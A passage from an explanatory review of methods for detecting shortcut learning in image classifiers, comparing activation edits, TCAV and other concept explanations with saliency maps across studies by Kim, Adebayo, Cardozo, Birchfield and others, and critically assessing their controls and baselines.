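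A ResNet50 and a vision transformer were tested on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with two misleading cues. In 86% to 93% of the image pairs, the share of a cue's influence removed by replacing the activations at its location became low at some layer, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, and stayed low for several layers. By then, information about the water had spread to locations where the activations were not replaced, such as the bird's body.

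In these tests the original image still contained the cue, although the paper's subtitle states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". The result therefore shows that deleting late activations at the cue's location can wrongly suggest that a network does not rely on the cue, but it doesn't undermine deleting the cue from the image. The researchers analysed only pairs in which removing the cue from the image had lowered the score, so their percentages do not show how common such reliance is.

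Another of their results suggests that the effect of deleting a cue from the image also depends on how the cue is deleted. They measured how far a prediction was from the prediction for a cue-free reference image, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is as far away as the original prediction. On average, deleting the cue from the image scored 0.36 on Waterbirds and 0.41 on UrbanCars. An exact copy of the reference image would have scored 0, so the deletion and the reference presumably filled the space left by the cue differently. Repeating a deletion test with several kinds of filling would show how much this matters.

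### What an edit can change by accident

Editing an image to remove a feature tests whether the network relies on that feature only if the edit changes nothing else. In Wang and Lu's experiments on Waterbirds, deleting the background lowered accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings from 98.1% to 93.0%. The loss of a useful cue would explain part of this drop, but part may come from the unnatural appearance of the edited images. A control edit like that of Nauta and colleagues would help separate the two causes.

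Some features cannot be changed on their own, even in principle. Changing the patient's sex in a chest X-ray may also change breast tissue and body size, and breast tissue can obscure part of the lungs. The analyst has to decide which of these differences count as part of "sex" before the test has a clear meaning.

Editing activations can easily remove the wrong concept. In the scanner example, the vector labeled "man" represents the tag. If an analyst removed this direction from the layer, the prediction would change because the disease score no longer responded to the tag, but the analyst might conclude that the network had relied on sex.

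Edited activations can also form combinations that no real image produces. Suppose two units are both 1 when a tag is present and both 0 when it is absent, and a later unit responds only when the first is higher than the second. On real images the first two units are always equal, so the later unit stays inactive and doesn't affect the prediction. If an analyst tries to remove the tag by setting only the second unit to 0, the later unit becomes active and may change the prediction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common interventions push activations outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them, while others activate pathways that distort the result. The paper proposes an additional training objective that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones.

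An edit can also remove too little. Wang and Lu point out that a concept may remain in a nonlinear form after a linear probe can no longer find it. This may explain why Pahde and colleagues' correction largely failed on their vision transformers.

A second shortcut can also hide the effect of removing the first. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which introduced UrbanCars, examines whether methods that reduce reliance on one shortcut increase reliance on another. If a network can recognise a city car from either the street or a nearby fire hydrant, deleting only one may have no effect. ConceptShap has the same problem with redundant concepts. The analyst needs to delete each cue separately and then both together.

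## Experiments that compare concept explanations with saliency maps

To compare saliency maps with concept explanations, researchers need networks with known shortcuts. They can then check whether each method reveals the shortcut, and whether it falsely indicates the same shortcut in a network that never learned it.

### Captions that are sometimes wrong

In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues compared it with saliency maps. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each one. They then trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, every caption named the right class. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word such as "rabbit".

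To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on photographs without captions. Judging by their accuracy, all four networks seemed to rely mainly on the picture to recognize cabs. Networks trained on noisier captions recognized cucumbers more accurately, so those trained on reliable captions had depended partly on the words.

TCAV gave similar results. The researchers made an "image" concept from each class's photographs and a "caption" concept from captioned pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. For cabs, the image concept scored higher than the caption concept in every network. For cucumbers, the image concept's score and the accuracy both rose with the noise level.

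Accuracy on photographs without captions is an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on captions. A network that can recognise a cab from either the picture or the word would classify every uncaptioned photograph of a cab correctly, but the word "cucumber" under a cab might still change its answer. Testing the networks on photographs with contradictory captions would show which cue determines their answers.

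The image concept was also an easy test for TCAV, because moving the activations towards "photograph of a cab" should raise the "cab" score in any network that can recognise cabs. The cucumber results are better evidence because the score there had to differ between networks.

The researchers then asked 50 online workers to judge the same networks from saliency maps. Each worker saw maps from one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two saliency methods. The methods were integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many copies of an image with random noise added. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

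Workers identified the more important concept from the maps only 52% of the time. Fifty people did six tasks each, and guessing on all 300 judgements would usually give a score between 44% and 56%. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference or rated the wrong concept higher. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one saliency method led them to the right answer, the other did not.

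This is good evidence that people struggle to read saliency maps, but weak evidence that TCAV is better, because the researchers read the TCAV results themselves and showed none to the workers. Readers can also see the answer to the workers' question directly in a chart with one bar for "image" and another for "caption", whereas workers using the maps had to compare highlighted pixels in two parts of a photograph.

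### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on more realistic tasks. Their networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and recognised ten breeds of dog. The researchers added an artefact (a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, such as the pre-puberty group for hands or grade 2 for knees.

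They trained a small network and a ResNet50, with five training runs for each condition. They used the spurious score to confirm that the flawed networks relied on the artefact and that the normal networks relied on none of the three artefacts.

They compared four saliency methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network. They measured the similarity between two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

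Three measures cover different situations:

- The known-signal measure compares the flawed network's map of an image containing the artefact with an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. A high score means that the map shows the shortcut.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' maps of an image without the artefact. A high score means that someone who sees only clean images is unlikely to notice a problem.
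- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image containing the artefact. A high score means that the normal network could look flawed.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map. The table shows the results for the tag.

| Task | Saliency method | Flawed network and ideal map | Normal network and ideal map | Both networks, tagged images | Both networks, clean images |
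|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
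| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the first column of scores that saliency maps can reveal a visible artefact when the reader already suspects it. The scores in the second column make this less useful, because a reader who judged a network by how closely its map resembled the tag would often suspect both the normal network and the flawed one. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better in the normal network (0.76) than in the flawed one (0.71). The flawed network's largest lead was only 0.21, for integrated gradients on hands.

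For every method except guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps were also more similar on tagged images (0.45 to 0.68) than on clean ones (0.32 to 0.42), even though the networks differ most in how they treat the tag. This is probably because the tag stands out visually and attracts attribution in both networks, as the watermarks did in the experiments by Clark and colleagues.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. The similarity between the flawed networks' maps and the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35, even though the reader in this test knows to look for blur.

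Two maps that are dark almost everywhere can have a high SSIM even if only one highlights the tag, because they agree over most of their area. This weakness affects all these scores, so a normal network's similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map doesn't prove that its map highlighted the tag.

### What the maps of clean images show

The cause-for-concern measure is meant to represent an engineer who doesn't know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the saliency methods do not reveal an unknown tag. The reasoning works for guided backpropagation, whose maps of clean images were moderately to highly similar in the two networks. For the other three methods, however, the maps of clean images did differ between the networks. Their similarity scores were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb.

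That difference may have nothing to do with the shortcut, because two normal networks that start training from different random weights also produce somewhat different maps. A score of 0.37 between a flawed and a normal network would be a strong warning sign if normal networks usually scored 0.8 against each other, but it would be uninformative if they scored 0.38. The researchers could have calculated this baseline similarity between normal networks from their five training runs for each condition, but they do not report it.

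An engineer would also need a baseline to compare with, because she has only one network's maps and cannot tell from a similarity of 0.37 what a normal network's map would have looked like.

The measure assumes that she never sees a tagged image, which is a particularly hard case. If all the images in one of five equally common classes have a tag, ten randomly chosen training images will include at least one tag 89% of the time. She would then have a chance to notice it, though she might still overlook it. The measure is better suited to rare artefacts, or to a review of images from a hospital that doesn't use tags.

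### TCAV on the same networks

For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested TCAV with six anatomical concepts: three groups of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist labelled these regions, and each concept had 325 example images. The researchers also tested the artefacts as concepts. They compared sets of TCAV scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, to decide whether the scores differed.

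TCAV revealed the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, when the artefact was one of the concepts tested. When only anatomical concepts were tested, their scores did not differ significantly between flawed and normal networks, so an analyst who tests only finger joints and wrists would have no reason to suspect a tag.

The second result is less certain than the first, because a test can miss a difference that exists. If this test compared a single score for each of the six regions, it could reach significance only when the two sets of scores hardly overlapped, so it would miss a smaller shift in the anatomical scores.

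The concept vector that Pahde and colleagues used for brightened X-rays captured much of what their network relied on, so TCAV's failure on blur also does not show that it misses every artefact that covers a large area.

Adebayo and colleagues judge TCAV less prone to false alarms than saliency maps, because their tests gave no sign that the normal networks relied on the artefacts. However, their published comparison is hard to interpret because it showed no significant difference between flawed and normal networks on the false-alarm measure. By their own definition, similar explanations on this measure indicate a risk of false alarms. Their separate test of average scores in the normal networks supports their conclusion better.

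The advantage probably depends on the example images, because in the experiments by Rane and colleagues, TCAV gave false alarms when the black circle accompanied melanoma in the test photographs. A fair test for false alarms needs examples in which the artefact is as strongly correlated with the label as it is in practice.

The researchers also tested the first step of ACE, which divides images into segments. This step put the tag in its own segment in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. The researchers did not run the later clustering and scoring steps on these segments, so the 25% does not measure how often ACE would find the shortcut.

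### When people judge the networks

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants saw the network's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or influential examples, which are the training images that most affected a prediction. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features.

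Of the 200 participants, about half had trained a machine learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
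| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who saw TCAV explanations gave the flawed network a median rating below 3, the midpoint of the scale. The researchers conclude that TCAV was the only explanation that worked, and only when participants had been warned.

The ratings of the normal network complicate this conclusion. Warned participants with TCAV gave it a median rating of 3, one point higher than they gave the flawed network. The gap was also one point for unwarned participants with TCAV and for participants with SmoothGrad, warned or not. The warning seems to have made people with TCAV rate both networks more strictly without helping them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale can hide smaller differences, so it would be better to compare the full distributions of ratings.

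Even without a warning, people rated the flawed network lower when they saw an explanation. The median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three explanations, and the researchers mark all three differences as statistically significant. Influential examples also lowered the rating of the normal network, so people may simply have become more cautious. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median only for the flawed network.

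The paper does not report how many people rated each of the 16 combinations in the table. If every participant had rated only one, each combination would have about 12 or 13 ratings. Some participants rated more than one, so the real number is probably higher, but a one-point difference between medians could still depend on a few people.

Earlier research gives little reason to expect better results from saliency maps. According to the review by Adebayo and colleagues, one study found that maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of a network but gave them limited help in predicting its answers to new images. Another, a large user study, found that saliency maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did.

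### Training a classifier to read the explanations

People may fail to detect a shortcut because an explanation contains no information about it, or because they cannot recognise the information. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the human reader with a classifier. It receives an explanation and guesses whether the network behind it relies on an artefact. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, or EDS:

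EDS = correct guesses / all explanations tested

A score of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than guessing. The score is based on a measure from information theory. If both kinds of network are equally common, the classifier's average loss, measured in bits, is:

average loss = 1 − D + error

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of flawed and normal networks. It is 0 if the two kinds of network produce explanations in the same proportions, and 1 if their explanations never coincide. The last term is the extra loss from an imperfect classifier. With a perfect classifier, the loss would give D directly. The researchers found their classifiers were usually not good enough for this, so they report accuracy instead.

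The researchers used two collections of computer-generated images of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artefacts: a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

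One experiment compared integrated gradients, a saliency method, with influential examples and Concept Model Extraction (CME), which predicts a short list of concepts from a network's activations. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

| Images and artefact | Integrated gradients | Influential examples | CME |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
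| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Saliency maps beat the concept method in five of the six comparisons. In the exception, noise on dSprites, the two methods differ by 2.7 percentage points, within the stated uncertainty of 4 points.

The saliency maps were informative even for images without the artefact. With the square on dSprites, the classifier was right for 83.7% of the maps from clean images of the affected class and 59.0% of those from clean images of another class. On 3dshapes, it was right every time in both cases. With CME, its accuracy on clean images ranged from 53% to 65% across all tests.

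CME's short output put it at a disadvantage. A saliency map has a number for every pixel, and a classifier can find patterns in those numbers that don't match any named concept. Suppose a concept method perfectly reports the shape and whether the artefact is present, and that normal networks never encode the artefact. On clean images, its reports would be the same for both kinds of network, so the classifier would have to guess. If half the images are clean, the highest possible score is 0.75. A person might still prefer the concept report, because it explicitly identifies the stripe that the network has detected.

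CME also measures what a network encodes rather than what its prediction depends on. The comparison therefore shows that one saliency method carried more information than one concept method, but not how TCAV or the extraction methods based on clustering and factorisation would have performed.

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about shortcuts, but that people cannot see it. Their results support the first point well, although the classifier may have detected something other than reliance on a shortcut. The flawed networks were trained on images with artefacts and the normal ones on clean images, and training on artefacts may change a network's maps even if the network never learns a shortcut. A better control would be a third group of networks trained with the artefact equally common in every class, as Clark and colleagues did with watermarks.

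The classifier was also trained on explanations from 70 networks with exactly the same artefact, whereas an engineer would not know the shortcut in advance. Training it on networks with squares and testing it on networks with stripes would show whether flawed networks share a recognisable trait.

The researchers based the second half of the claim on their own impression of the maps, because they did not test human readers. They note that maps of clean images from unaffected 3dshapes classes showed no obvious sign of a shortcut, although the classifier almost always labeled these images correctly.

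Their results also raise doubts about the SSIM scores in the earlier study. They applied the measures of Adebayo and colleagues to maps of pure noise, which contain no information about the network. These maps scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for ideal maps. The classifier, by contrast, was right for 51.2% of the noise maps and 82.3% of the ideal ones. Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities close to zero between random images, so the result probably depends on how researchers scale the maps before comparing them. An SSIM of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same procedure.

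### Looking for a marker that is not there

A saliency map of a clean image could reveal a shortcut by highlighting the empty place where the artefact usually appears. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, tests this on small photographs of cats and automobiles. Birchfield trained one network on 300 unaltered photographs of each class, and a second on a set in which every automobile photograph had a white square, 5 pixels wide, in the top left corner.

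The first network was 83.5% accurate with the marker and 86.5% without it. The second was 98.0% accurate with the marker and 63.0% without it, so it had learned the shortcut. The next measurement was how often the brightest point of a saliency map fell inside the marker's 25 pixels.

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 0% | 0% |
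| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

On 92% of clean photographs, the flawed network's Grad-CAM map peaked in the empty corner where the marker would go. The marker would cover only about 2.4% of a photograph 32 pixels wide, so this is unlikely to be chance.

The absence of a marker can also be evidence. If the network treats a white square in the corner as a sign of an automobile, then its absence suggests a cat. The plain gradient can also highlight an empty area, as it did around the ball in Breakout. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would be less likely to highlight a dark corner.

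The control is incomplete because the table has no result for the first network on clean photographs, so it does not directly show how often a normal network's map peaks in an empty corner. The 0% on marked photographs suggests that this is rare, since a network that does not respond to a bright square in the corner probably does not respond to an empty corner either. But Adebayo and colleagues' results also lack a baseline for clean images, and one would have been easy to calculate here.

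This is also a small teaching example, from a book that, according to its preface, an AI model wrote from online course notes. The table compares only two networks. In the training set, the marker appeared on every automobile, always in the same place. A marker whose position varied between images would leave no single empty place to highlight. The experiment needs repeating with more networks and rarer artefacts.

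If this result holds, it weakens the claim that people cannot see such information. Someone looking at one map might dismiss a bright corner as noise, but would probably become suspicious after seeing the same empty corner highlighted in 18 of 20 maps. However, Birchfield warns that the maps help only if someone knows to check, and the test counted peaks inside a region whose position was already known. An experiment could test whether people notice the pattern by showing them sets of clean maps without telling them what to look for.

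### When almost every image has the artefact

Researchers can also pool saliency maps automatically with SpRAy, which groups images by their maps. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy in a setting meant to resemble medicine, with little data and an extremely strong correlation between the spurious feature and the label. They report that it performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups.

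Imbalance is a problem because SpRAy finds a shortcut by separating images that the network classifies in different ways. If 98 of 100 images in a class have the artefact, the two without it may be too few to form a group. The maps of the other 98 could still show the artefact, but the reviewer would have to recognise it without a second group for comparison.

The study mainly compared ways of correcting networks. Most of the methods require labels showing which images have the spurious feature, so the researchers ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. Two of the methods use concept vectors to represent the spurious feature. When they use SpRAy's labels, SpRAy finds the examples from saliency maps and the concept vector then represents what those examples share, so labeling mistakes can carry over into the concept vector. The study does not compare SpRAy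 with concept extraction as a way of finding the shortcut.

### Which shortcuts each method has revealed

The results depend on where the shortcut appears and on whether the reader already suspects it. The table combines the comparisons above with the most relevant tests of each method on its own. An empty cell means that none of these studies tested that case. The last two rows leave out the frequency maps of Vielhaben and colleagues and the frequency concepts of Holzapfel and colleagues, because the frequencies in those experiments were legitimate evidence for the task.

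| Shortcut | Reader's knowledge | Saliency maps | Concept explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, such as a tag | Known | Adebayo and colleagues: maps matched the tag, but often almost as well in normal networks | Adebayo and colleagues: TCAV detected the tag and the stripes |
| Local, such as a tag | Unknown | Lapuschkin and colleagues: maps revealed the horse tag. Birchfield: maps of clean images peaked where the marker had been | Pahde and colleagues: channel relevances grouped photographs with rulers. Adebayo and colleagues: ACE's first step isolated the tag in 25% of examples |
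| Overlapping the object | Known | Zhou and colleagues: no method consistently marked the altered area | Nicolson and colleagues: TCAV gave a probable false alarm for colour |
| Overlapping the object | Unknown | | Vitry and colleagues: factorisation missed the grey of the digit nine |
| Diffuse, such as blur or brightness | Known | Adebayo and colleagues: maps did not match the blurred background. Clark and colleagues: deconvolution detected a lightness shortcut | Adebayo and colleagues: TCAV missed the blur |
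| Diffuse, such as blur or brightness | Unknown | Adebayo and colleagues: maps of clean images differed, but there was no baseline | Pahde and colleagues: example images did not make the brightness visible |
| Frequency-based, such as a hum | Known | | |
| Frequency-based, such as a hum | Unknown | | |
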